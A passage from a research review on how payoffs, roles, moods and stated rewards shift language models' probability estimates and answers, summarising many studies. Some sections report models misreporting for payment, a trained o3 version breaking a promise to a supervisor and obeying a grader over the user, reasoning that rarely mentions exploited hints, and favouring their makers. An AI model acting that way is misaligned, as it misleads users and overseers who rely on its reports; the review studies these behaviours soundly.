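| Claude Sonnet 3.7, football | 50% | 66.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3, quidditch | 50% | 62.5% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek V3, quidditch | 25% | 40.0% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V3, quidditch | 75% | 82.5% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus, urn, told to feel hopeful | 50% | 65.7% | 35.5% |
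| Gemini 2.5 Pro, urn, told to feel hopeful | 50% | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking, urn, told to feel hopeful | 50% | 52.5% | 45.0% |

When the commentator gave the Griffins a 75% chance, DeepSeek V3, in the role of an opposing fan, gave them 26%. That is 49 points below the stated odds, compared with 17 points below when the stated odds were 50%. The larger gap may reflect a misreading of the question rather than extreme pessimism about a rival.

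The remaining shifts are too large to be noise from ten runs, but they may not be general. With four models, four scenarios and two kinds of role-play, a two-way shift at even odds could have turned up in 32 places, and it turned up clearly in two. Ten runs of the same prompt show how consistently a model answers that prompt, not how it would answer a reworded one, and Yongsatianchot and Marsella did not systematically try other wordings. The number of simulated trials made no difference. (The paper's main text gives this number as 100 or 10,000, but its appendix lists values from 100 to 2,000.)

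### How this compares with people

Yongsatianchot and Marsella contrast the flat results for the urn with human experiments such as Irwin's, in which people showed wishful thinking about abstract draws without being told to feel hopeful. The contrast is weaker than it looks because Irwin's students made yes-or-no predictions, while the models gave probabilities. People who were asked for probabilities also showed almost no effect. Asking the models to guess the colour of the ball would match Irwin's experiment more closely, but Yongsatianchot and Marsella did not do this.

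The sports results look less like human behavior. Claude Sonnet 3.7's desirability effect in football was 26.5 points, even though the prompt had just given the odds. The farmers and bakers in Mayraz's study, who had to judge an uncertain price, differed by about 4% of the possible range. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but a model playing a fan seems to exaggerate the bias an average person would show.

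Stating the odds may also hide a bias, because the model can copy the number from the prompt, which a forecaster of real events cannot do.

All ten models are from early 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would respond to the same prompts.

### Stakes for the user and for the model's maker

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested a question that a real user might ask. In each prompt, a user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company and then asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop within five years. The question had three phrasings, and within each phrasing only the company varied, among six options. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the investment was in Anthropic, their maker, than when it was in another company. GPT models showed no such difference, and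 Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities when the investment was in its own maker, Google.

A burst bubble would hurt the user's investment in every version of this prompt. The comparison therefore shows that the identity of the company affected the estimates, but not how the user's stake affected them. Testing that would have required a version with no investment or with a bet on a crash. The company could matter for a legitimate reason if the models took the question to be about that firm's prospects, and some of their written reasoning does discuss the firm in particular.

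Betley and colleagues addressed this with a question in which nobody has money at stake. The user shares a post in which the AI critic Gary Marcus argues that language models will not lead to artificial general intelligence, and asks how likely it is that any company will get there with language models. The post ends by tagging one company, which has no bearing on the answer because the question is about any company. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities when the tag was Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro again gave lower ones when it was Google.

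Betley and colleagues attribute these shifts to values that the models acquired in training. If so, a model can prefer some outcomes even when the prompt states no payoff, and any payoff an experimenter adds is combined with those existing preferences. The company effects were small, though, and the researchers developed most of their tasks on Claude models, which makes the comparison between companies unfair to Claude. A model that shows no bias may also lack the preference that the researchers were testing for.

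*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that, in word-association tasks, models paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. When the researchers gave a model a false identity, its preferences followed that identity instead of the true one. If the same holds for forecasts, telling Claude that another company made it should move its estimates in that company's favour.

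### Bets, feelings and probabilities

A stake can change what a model does without changing the probability it states. The best evidence comes from an investment experiment in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026), although the experiment did not vary the payoffs. Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, chose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that paid either $10 or −$10. The chance of $10 was 75% for a good stock and 25% for a bad one. The models were not told which kind of stock they had, but the payments over six rounds gave evidence about it.

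Before each choice, the model received a picture and described the memories it brought to mind. Some pictures were cheerful, such as a successful marriage proposal, and others were grim. Although the instructions said the pictures were unrelated to the investment, moving from the most negative to the most positive pictures raised the share of stock choices by 16.8 percentage points.

After each round, the model also estimated the probability that the stock was good. These estimates averaged 49%, against a correct average of 50%, and followed the payments closely. The pictures changed them by about 0.03 percentage points for each tenth of the range from negative to positive, which was indistinguishable from zero. If the stock is good with probability p, its expected payment is 5p − 5(1 − p) dollars, which exceeds the bond's $3 only when p is above 0.8. Models often bought the stock when their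 stated probability was much lower, and still did so when Zheng told them to base the choice on that probability alone.

The order of the questions accounts for part of this result. In the main experiment, the model saw the picture, chose an asset and saw the stock's payment before estimating the probability. When Zheng asked for the estimate straight after the picture, the picture had a small but statistically significant effect on it. Mood can therefore affect stated probabilities, though they seem harder to change than choices.

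Anyone who infers a model's beliefs from its bets could mistake such a shift in risk-taking for optimism. The danger is probably smaller with stronger models. Zheng found that the pictures had weaker effects on the GPT-5.4 models, and Smolin and Wilder found that the most capable models they tested came close to acting on a fixed threshold of inferred belief.

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked nine trained assistants how winning or losing amounts between 20 pence and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. When each amount came in a separate prompt, the ratings barely depended on it. The fitted ratings grew as a power of the amount, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. GPT-4o-mini's exponents were no higher than 0.03, so its fitted rating for a win sixty times larger was at most about 13% higher. Most of the models also rated gains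 as more intense than equal losses. For example, Gemini 3 Flash rated large wins at almost 50 and large losses at only about −25.

When two of the models rated all the amounts in one prompt, the ratings became almost proportional to the money. Five of the nine models also chose according to the amounts, taking a 50:50 gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure alternative and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. Weaker models did much worse; for example, GPT-4o-mini took 54% of the gambles that were worth less. The ratings of feelings did not reliably predict choices better than the amounts of money did.

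Marks and Vollberg fixed the odds at 50:50 and did not ask for probabilities, so their results are only indirect evidence about the desirability effect. But if a stake shifts a model's estimate through how good or bad the outcome sounds, the results suggest two predictions. A prompt with a single prize should have about the same effect whether the prize is $100 or $10,000, and a possible gain should move the estimate more than an equal loss. In Engelmann and colleagues' human experiments, by contrast, the threat of loss produced the optimism. The plain urn prompts cannot test either prediction because they did not move the models' estimates. Three models' estimates did move when the prompt told the character to feel hopeful, but the possible gain did not consistently move them further from 50% than the possible loss did.

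Some evidence also suggests that models do not work towards a stated payoff as a person might. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared what models wrote when different outcomes were at stake, including some that the models had strongly favored in earlier answers. Higher stakes did not improve the outputs, and a prompt with 1,000 lives at stake produced nothing better than a prompt with no stakes. A stated payoff could still bias a model's estimates, because bias does not require effort, but this result makes a desire for the money a less likely cause.

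### What could cause a shift

If a model gives an event a higher probability when the event benefits its character, the model may be imitating an optimistic person. Human writing is full of fans who overrate their teams, and a model given the prompt "You are Taylor" is meant to answer as such a person would. This explanation fits the early-2025 results best. The clear shifts appeared only when the model had an assigned character, and they appeared in sport, where biased fans are familiar. In the urn task, shifts appeared only after the prompt stated a hope for a particular outcome.

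*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) provides similar evidence. It repeated four studies of political reasoning on models with no assigned character, and the models did not reproduce the human pattern. Emotional instructions can also strongly affect risky choices. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), prompts that induced fear made models refuse almost every gamble, while prompts that induced anger made them gamble more, even when the gamble was worth less than the sure amount.

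One way to test for imitation is to ask, about the same scene, both how likely the Sharks are to win and what probability Taylor would give. A model that is only imitating a fan should answer the first question with the stated odds and the second with a higher number. Another way is to keep Taylor's team the same but describe Taylor as a fan who always expects the worst. The model's estimate for the Sharks should then fall below the stated odds if it is imitating Taylor, but still rise above them if the bias comes from the stake itself.

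Positive wording is a simpler explanation. A prompt about winning $10,000 contains cheerful language, which may make a high number a more likely continuation, whoever benefits. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) shows that describing the same probabilities as gains or as losses often changed the advice that models gave, mostly by moving it into or out of "uncertain" and rarely by turning a yes into a no. When the prompt stated the chances of both the good and the bad outcome, advice under the two descriptions differed only about as much as it does between repeated runs of one prompt.

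The hopeful urn prompts provide mixed evidence on whether wording explains the shifts in the estimates. In the tutorial round, where drawing blue neither won nor lost money, the sentence about feeling hopeful was enough to raise the estimates of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3 Opus above the stated 50%. But with the same sentence, estimates were well below 50% when a blue ball would lose Taylor the money, so they also depended on which outcome the payoff gave Taylor reason to hope for. An experimenter could isolate the wording by attaching the prize to something irrelevant, such as a raffle in which the contestant has just won $10,000. If the estimate for the blue ball rises as much as it does when blue wins the money, the wording is responsible.

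Models can also judge good and bad events differently when nobody has a stake in them. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) gave models new evidence about patients and measured how far their risk estimates moved. Strong evidence that a patient was getting worse moved the estimates 19.65 percentage points further than equally strong evidence of improvement. An experiment that compared an illness with a recovery could therefore find apparent pessimism unrelated to payoffs. Measuring the desirability effect avoids this problem because it compares estimates of the same event.

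A model may also treat the payoff as a clue about the odds, which can be reasonable. Someone who is about to invest in a company may have good grounds for confidence in it, so the planned investment could raise the model's estimate that the company will succeed. But a game show that offers $10,000 for a blue ball has a reason to put few blue balls in the urn, so a large prize should lower the estimate. Wishful thinking would raise it, so the two effects could cancel out and leave an average effect of zero.

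The winning colour is no longer a clue to what is in the urn if the prompt says that a coin toss chose it after someone had drawn the ball. If the model's probability still shifts, the shift is not an inference about the organiser's motives. Another useful test is to give the prize to a stranger. "Another contestant wins $10,000 if the ball is blue" carries the same information about the urn as a prize for the model's character, but it gives that character nothing to hope for.

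Finally, the estimate may drift towards the number in the payoff. Psychologists call this anchoring, and *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier work that found it in GPT-3's numerical estimates. A $100 payoff is an obvious possible anchor when the question asks for a number from 0 to 100. Anchoring should pull the estimate in the same direction whether the character would win or lose the $100, so it cancels out of the desirability effect when both versions use the same amount, as the urn prompts did. It cannot explain the football and quidditch results, which involved no money. An experimenter can measure anchoring by writing the same prize as $90 and as 9,000 cents. Because the value is the same, a difference between the estimates would come from the digits.

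A stake may also hint at which conclusion the user or employer wants. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) found that instructions to pursue profit changed how severe models judged a risk to be, given identical evidence, even when the instructions included a warning that missing a real risk would be costly. The profit instruction was an assigned goal that favoured one judgment over another, not a payoff on an uncertain event. To separate this influence from a desirability effect, a researcher could state in the prompt that the employer profits if the risk is real, and ask for a severity rating as before. A model that was only favouring the employer's profit should then rate the risk as more severe.

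## Money, points or approval for giving a particular answer

A payoff for a particular answer specifies which conclusion is rewarded, whereas an instruction to pursue profit leaves the model to work out which conclusion would suit the employer. Suppose a prompt about the closed bridge promises $100 for any estimate of 80% or higher, and a model that would otherwise have written 60% writes 80%. A model responding to the incentive would be expected to give this number, but the number does not show whether the model now considers the outcome any more likely.

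The model may have read the offer of $100 for a high number as an indirect instruction to give one. Or it may have treated the prompt as a game and given the answer that wins the money, which requires no opinion about the bridge. The offer could also have changed the estimate itself. The model might take it as a sign that somebody well informed expects the bridge to reopen, or might look for reasons to justify a high number and find some convincing. If someone then asked the same question without the offer, a model that was following an instruction or playing a game should return to 60%, while a model whose estimate had changed should stay near 80%.

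### Points against pain

An early experiment on stated rewards shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024), nine models played a game with the stated goal of maximizing points. They chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In one version, the prompt said that choosing 3 would also bring momentary pain, with an intensity from 1 to 10 or a description from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In another version, it said that choosing 2 would bring pleasure.

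When the prompt mentioned no pain or pleasure, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs. The prompt had told the models to maximize points, so this could reflect obedience as easily as an attraction to points. The results with pain or pleasure added are more informative because nothing in the prompt told the models to care about either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the numerical pain rating was low, and mostly chose a lower number once it passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity but almost never gave up a point for pleasure.

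Keeling and colleagues suggest that much of this comes from training. Training to be harmless could explain why some models avoided even slight pain, and why Claude 3 Opus usually refused to play when the pain was "extremely intense", sometimes objecting to self-harm even in a hypothetical game. Training to be helpful could explain why other models kept to the stated goal and ignored pleasure. They also allow that a model might represent how pain motivates people and use this to imitate them, without itself being motivated by pain. Some models may have misread the scale, since Command R+ went back to taking three points when the pain was "excruciating".

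*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) later extended the test to rewards and penalties described without the words "pain" and "pleasure". *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) found a simple pattern in the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B-it, a small open model, that separates prompts about pain from prompts about pleasure. This shows that the model represents which sensation a prompt describes, but it could do so without being influenced by it.

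No choice in the points game was true or false, so the experiments show that one stated payoff can outweigh another, but not that a payoff can make a model's report less truthful.

### Paying for a wrong number

In *Read, Then Shade?*, Hasani Balyani (2026) directly tested whether four small open models that accept images would misreport for payment. Each picture showed a red circle above a number line from 0 to 20. The model advised a client who could not see the picture and would move to whatever number the model reported. One prompt offered the highest payment if the client ended up at the circle's true position, and another if the client ended up exactly three places to one side of it. Both prompts stated that the payments were simulated. In some trials, the prompt gave the circle's position in words instead of showing a picture.

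The main experiment used three of the models, with these results:

| Correct or paid-for reports, out of 120 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, neutral question with no payment: correct | 120 | 120 | 75 |
| Picture, payment for the truth: correct | 120 | 120 | 48 |
| Position in words, payment for three places off: paid number | 120 | 120 | 19 |
| Picture, payment for three places off: paid number | 87 | 115 | 6 |
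| Picture, plain instruction to shift by three: requested number | 120 | 120 | 19 |

When the prompt gave the circle's position in words, both Qwen models still gave the client the number they were paid to report every time. The payoff changed their reports but is unlikely to have changed their estimates, because the prompt had just told them where the circle was.

The models' tendency to follow instructions explains much of the pattern, but not all of it. When the position was given in words, Gemma shifted its report by three in all 30 trials that told it to, but gave the paid number in only 19 of 120 trials that offered money for the same shift. The smaller Qwen model could follow an instruction to shift the number it read from a picture, but was less reliable when the prompt offered a payment instead. Payoffs sometimes work less well than instructions, perhaps because the model has to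 infer from them what to do.

The wording of the payoff mattered a great deal. Hasani Balyani tried five phrasings of the same payoff on the smaller Qwen model, and under one of them it almost never gave the paid number. If the model had a settled desire for the money, its answers should not depend so much on phrasing. But three of the four models gave the paid number in every trial that described the position in words, even when told that the client wanted the true position. The prompt called the payments simulated, so a model could reasonably have treated the exercise as a game with an imaginary client.

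An average can hide variation in how a model responds to payment. In a pilot with 100 pictures, the smaller Qwen model shifted its reports by an average of 2.7 places, close to the 3.0 places it shifted when it had the position in words. But it gave the exact paid number for only 68 pictures and reported the truth for 20. Some of the other reports overshot by enough to bring the average back up. A study of paid probabilities should therefore publish the spread of the answers along with the mean.

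Models also respond more to a payoff when they do not have to calculate it. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose from a menu of truthful and distorted reports under rules that made either a distorted report or the truth most profitable. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of every report, the models switched almost completely between distortion and truth as the rules changed. They chose the truth much less often when the prompt only described the rules, even where the truth was most profitable. A flat prize for saying 80% might therefore move a model's estimates more than a bonus that rises with the reported probability, because working out the best answer for that bonus takes some algebra.

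Competitive payoffs do not reliably produce strategic lying either. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) compared what 18 models announced to another player with what they then did. Only four contradicted their own messages significantly more often in a competitive game, where misleading the other player could benefit the model, than in a game that rewards coordination.

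### Praise for caution or for confidence

A prompt can also offer approval for a manner of answering instead of a particular answer. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, tried this on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. They gave it the same maths problems, such as converting a number to another base or finding the day of the week for a date, with prompts that praised either caution when the model was uncertain or confident, concise answers. They ran each kind of prompt 24 times at medium reasoning effort and 24 times at high.

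| Result | Praise for caution | Praise for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, medium effort | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Accuracy, high effort | 0.792 | 0.667 |
| Share of answers with cautious wording | 0.125 to 0.167 | 0.042 |
| Confident errors | 4 | 8 |

Ahmed and colleagues count a wrong answer as a confident error if it is not a refusal and contains no expression of doubt such as "might" or "probably". The measure therefore depends on wording, and the model never stated a numerical probability. The counts of 4 and 8 confident errors fit the high-effort runs, in which 5 answers were wrong with praise for caution and 8 with praise for confidence. If the counts come from those runs, three-quarters of the difference reflects more correct answers with praise for caution, and the rest is one wrong answer that was worded cautiously.

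These samples are too small to establish either difference. An accuracy of 0.792 is 19 correct answers out of 24, and 0.667 is 16. If the kind of praise had no effect, an accuracy gap at least this large would still occur by chance about half the time, and a gap at least as large as 4 confident errors against 8 would occur about a third of the time. An experiment would need roughly 200 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 12.5 percentage points in accuracy.

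The cause would be unclear even with a larger sample. Praising caution when uncertain is close to instructing the model to use cautious wording, so an increase in such wording is weak evidence of a desire for approval. The model also wrote about 550 more characters of reasoning when the prompt praised caution than when it praised confidence, which might have improved its answers. No version of the prompt praised neither style, so the comparison cannot show whether praise for caution reduced the errors or praise for confidence added to them.

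### What a model believes its grader wants

Approval may matter more to a model if training has taught the model to seek it. In reinforcement learning, the rewards that shape a model come from a grader, which is often software. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether this process makes models do what they believe the grader will reward, even against the wishes of users or developers. They studied four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training.

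To change the model's beliefs, the researchers trained it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described the grader's preferences. For each comparison, they made two copies of the model. One copy learned, for example, that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and that users preferred single ones, while the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared the code. If the model follows the grader's preferences, the first copy should use double quotation marks more often.

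The documents give the grader and someone else conflicting preferences. Otherwise, a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style might adopt it because it infers that users like it too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a style, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. A promise of approval for a high estimate could create the same problem if the model treats the promise as information about what the user needs.

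As training progressed, the model sided more with the grader, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, while its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

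These results suggest that a model's response to stated approval could depend on how much reinforcement learning it has had. They also make it plausible that mentions of graders or scores, which resemble training conditions, affect a model differently from mentions of money. But the results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the researchers did not ask for probabilities.

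A model carries a belief from further training into every task, and nothing in the question draws attention to it. When the same information is stated in the prompt, the model can treat it as false, ignore it, or recognize it as part of a test. Højmark and colleagues also ran the experiment with the preferences stated in the prompt, and those results were much harder to interpret.

The o3 versions reliably followed the grader's stated preference only when the prompt also told them to think about what each party wanted. The late version was not consistently more responsive than the early one. When the preferences were in the user's message, swapping the grader's and the users' preferences changed the late version's style by 69 percentage points and the early version's by 56. When the conflict was between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, the changes were 48 points for the late version and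 50 for the early one. The early version shifted more when the preferences were in the developer or system message.

GPT-5.5, a later model that did have safety training, could switch from favouring the grader's preferences to leaning against them. When the preferences were in the user's message, it favoured the grader's over users' by 40 points and over the leadership's by 19. Adding one line that tends to make models consider whether they are being tested changed these figures to −5 and −9. In some of its reasoning, GPT-5.5 described the conflict as a possible trap.

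The late o3 version also scored lower than the early one on a standard test of following instructions. Højmark and colleagues point out that this could make it respond less to any stated preference, whatever its attitude to graders. The same ambiguity applies to the bridge example, where a model that ignores an offer of $100 for saying 80% might be indifferent to the money or just poor at following hints in prompts.

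The reward is easier to separate from the instruction when the two conflict. In an example from the project's blog post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a late o3 version for a random odd number, while a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. It clearly disobeyed the user, but it may have treated the stray block as an instruction with more authority than the user's.

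### Whether the reasoning mentions the reward

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this might show why they gave a rewarded answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested how often models reported an outside influence in this reasoning. The experiment gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. One of the six kinds of hint was a statement that an automated grader expected a particular letter. Others included appeals to someone's opinion or to consistency with an earlier answer.

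Young looked only at the 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the lowest and highest rates of any model. Acknowledgment was least common for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and to someone's opinion (53.9%), so it was more common for the grader hint than for either. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who read only the answers would usually miss it. These rates are approximate, because different ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

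Young also describes an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that influenced its answers 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit such hints more, they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. A model's failure to mention a payoff is therefore weak evidence that the payoff had no influence, especially if training rewarded the model for using such cues.

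An admission is more informative, but it does not always show whether the estimate changed. The answer a grader expects is usually correct, so a model that chooses it may have sincerely concluded that it is right. A promise of $100 for choosing B gives less information about whether B is correct, and none if the prompt says a coin toss picked B.

### Paying for a probability

Apparently no published study has offered a model a reward for a particular answer and measured the effect on a numerical probability. Hasani Balyani's study came closest, but the circle had a definite position that the model could read or that the prompt stated. A probability estimate has more room to change, because the same evidence about a bridge can support 60% or 70% without either being an obvious mistake.

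A fairly simple experiment would use a few hundred unresolved events for which a model's ordinary estimates range from 10% to 90%, and ask about each event in separate conversations. One prompt would offer no payoff, one would offer $100 for an estimate of at least 80%, and one would offer $100 for an estimate of at most 20%. A fourth would instruct the model to report at least 80%, and a fifth would say that a stranger will receive $100 for such an estimate, to show the effect of merely mentioning the number. Some of the paid prompts would add that a café owner will rely on the estimate when ordering stock. After each reply, the experimenter would ask what estimate the model would give without any payment and how much stock it would advise ordering. Finally, a fresh copy of the model would give its own estimate after reading the reasoning from the first reply, with the final number and every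 mention of the offer removed.

If the paid estimate is 80% but the unpaid estimate and the advice still fit 60%, the payoff changed only the number the model reported. If the unpaid estimate and the advice both move towards 80%, the model's estimate may have changed, or the model may be keeping its later answers consistent with its first. The fresh copy helps distinguish these because it has given no earlier answer. If it also gives higher estimates than copies that read reasoning from unpaid conversations, the offer changed the reasoning as well as the number. A similar increase under the plain instruction would suggest that the offer worked as an instruction, while a drop back to 60% when the café owner relies on the number would suggest that the model had treated the question as a game. A model that raises an estimate of 10% to 80% as readily as it raises one of 70% is not weighing the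 money against accuracy, unless the bonus is very large.

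## Payment for accuracy: tips, threats and stated scoring rules

An accuracy payoff rewards being right without favouring any particular answer. If a prompt offers $100 for the correct choice in a multiple-choice test, the best reply is the option most likely to be right, which a helpful model would pick anyway. The money can therefore improve the answers only if it leads the model to do more or better work. When the question asks for a probability, the payoff may also make the model's stated probabilities bolder or more cautious without improving the judgment behind them.

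### Tips and threats

Some users believe that models answer better when promised money or threatened. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions. The first was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a doctorate in the relevant field score 65% on it. The second was a set of 100 engineering questions, with ten options each, from MMLU-Pro, a broader academic test.

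Each model answered every question with a plain prompt and with eight variations. Two variations promised a tip for a correct answer, one of $1,000 and the other of a trillion dollars. Three each made a different threat if the model answered wrong, which was to punch it, report it to HR or kick a puppy. One said the question was very important to the user's career. Another was written as an email saying the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all of 100 trials. The last cast the model as an expert who needed money for a mother's cancer treatment and could earn $1 billion by doing a good job. Each model answered each question 25 times per prompt, which gave 4,950 answers per prompt and model on GPQA Diamond and 2,500 on MMLU-Pro.

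Neither tips nor threats reliably raised the average score. Of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each set of questions, five were statistically significant on GPQA Diamond and ten on MMLU-Pro, and fourteen of those fifteen involved the two Gemini models. On MMLU-Pro, the shutdown email sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores because they tended to respond to the email instead of answering the question. The cancer story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by almost ten percentage points, but that prompt combined an expert role, a killed predecessor, a hint about checking one's work and a payment, so the payment may not have contributed to the increase.

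Scores on single questions changed much more: some rose by up to 36 points and others fell by up to 35. Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which questions a given prompt would help, and chance may explain many of these swings. With 25 runs per prompt, 36 points is a difference of nine answers. If a model has an even chance of getting a question right, two batches of 25 runs with the same prompt will differ by at least nine correct answers about once in 60 tries. GPQA Diamond alone provided 1,584 comparisons for each model, so several swings this large would appear by chance even if only a fraction of the questions were that uncertain. Repeating the runs on the questions whose scores changed most would show which effects were real.

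### Fifty cents for each correct answer

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question in 23 newer models, ranging from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.4. They used eight tasks from experimental economics, where researchers use them to see how hard people will work for pay. The tasks included adding three numbers, counting the zeros in a grid of 150 digits, solving a small sudoku and copying out distorted text. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each of five prompts. Four prompts included a statement about pay, with or without a human role, and the fifth mentioned neither.

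| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No mention of pay or of a human role | 68.5% |
| No payment for performance | 68.1% |
| $0.50 for each correct answer | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", no payment | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", $0.50 for each correct answer | 68.6% |

Offering money made no detectable difference, and neither did telling the model that it was human, although a model that imitates people might have been expected to work harder for pay when playing a human. The effects on particular models and tasks were mostly within ten percentage points, or two answers out of 20, and their direction followed no pattern.

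With 3,680 answers per prompt, the standard errors that Belotti and colleagues report are small enough to limit any gain from the offer of 50 cents to about two points. An effect of the size found in people is still possible. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiment with red and blue dots, a much larger bonus raised accuracy by only about 1.6 points.

Belotti and colleagues explain their result by saying that a language model has no effort to adjust, since each query sets off a fixed computation. This is too strong for models that reason in text before answering, which can use more computation by writing more reasoning. The experiment gave them little opportunity to do so. It set models with adjustable reasoning effort to high in every condition, limited each reply to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) including the reasoning, and marked any reply that ran over as wrong. A promise of money that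 led a model to reason for longer could even have lowered its score by pushing replies over the limit. Testing for extra effort would require a generous limit and a count of the reasoning tokens under each prompt.

### Larger stakes

People might ignore 50 cents but pay attention to $500. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, varied the size of the stakes in an investment task. In each of 25 rounds, a model divided 100 points between two assets. Only one asset would pay out, and each was equally likely to be that one. The return per point changed from round to round. Cautious and bold investors can reasonably choose differently, so there is no single correct way to divide the points, and Wang and colleagues scored the choices for consistency. A score of 1 means that some stable set of preferences could explain all 25 choices, and lower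 scores mean that the choices contradict one another. In a second version, the model divided the points between itself and a stranger.

The standard prompt stated that one round, picked at random, would determine the model's payoff. Removing this statement made little difference to the four models tested. The largest reported change was a 0.004 fall in GPT-4o's nearly perfect score on the investment task. Removing the statement may not have caused this fall, because the prompt without it also told the model to choose whatever it liked most instead of maximizing its payoff.

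Wang and colleagues then multiplied the returns by 10, 100 and 1,000. One model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, became less consistent as the stakes rose, and its score on the investment task fell from 0.980 to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802. A small model's difficulty with large numbers seems a more likely cause than a change in its attitude to risk, which would not explain the drop. Each score compares choices made at a single level of stakes, and someone who becomes more cautious with larger sums can still choose consistently. Multiplying both returns by the same number also leaves the trade-off between the assets unchanged.

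These three experiments measured whether answers were correct or choices were consistent, and none asked for a probability. A promised tip could make a model more confident in all its answers without changing how many are correct.

### Tips and scoring rules in forecasting

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B for probabilities on 100 yes-or-no questions about topics such as elections, share prices and the weather. The answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. One prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 others modified it. One of the modified prompts mentioned a tip, another mentioned a scoring rule, and two stressed how much an accurate forecast mattered to the user.

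| Prompt | Average distance of forecasts from 50% | Change in Brier score, main analysis | Change in Brier score, simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13.4 points | | |
| Tip | 16.0 points | +0.006 | +0.002 |
| Scoring rule | 14.8 points | +0.006 | +0.002 |
| High personal stakes for the user | 14.2 points | +0.004 | 0.000 |
| Important to the user's career | 13.4 points | +0.004 | 0.000 |

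A positive change means less accurate forecasts. None of these changes was statistically significant. The main analysis allowed for differences between questions and between models, while the simpler one averaged each prompt's difference from the plain prompt. Even the simpler analysis is consistent with an improvement of at most about 0.01 from the tip or the scoring rule. The models had ample room to improve, since their average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

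The tip seems to have made the forecasts bolder, by 2.6 points on average. A forecaster trying to maximize its payoff could have reason to do this, because a vague promise to reward accuracy can be read as a rule that pays most for extreme forecasts. But 34 of the 37 altered prompts, including many unrelated to rewards, produced bolder forecasts than the plain prompt. The scoring-rule prompt, at 14.8 points, had about the same effect as a prompt called Deep Breath, at 14.6. The tip had a larger effect than either, but Schoenegger and colleagues do not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

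The models gave fewer usable forecasts when the prompt appealed to the user's high personal stakes, so the researchers could compare only 360 of those forecasts with the plain prompt, versus 391 for the tip. Pressure may make some models decline to commit to a forecast, although a few prompts without such pressure also led to fewer usable forecasts.

### Announcing that squared error will count

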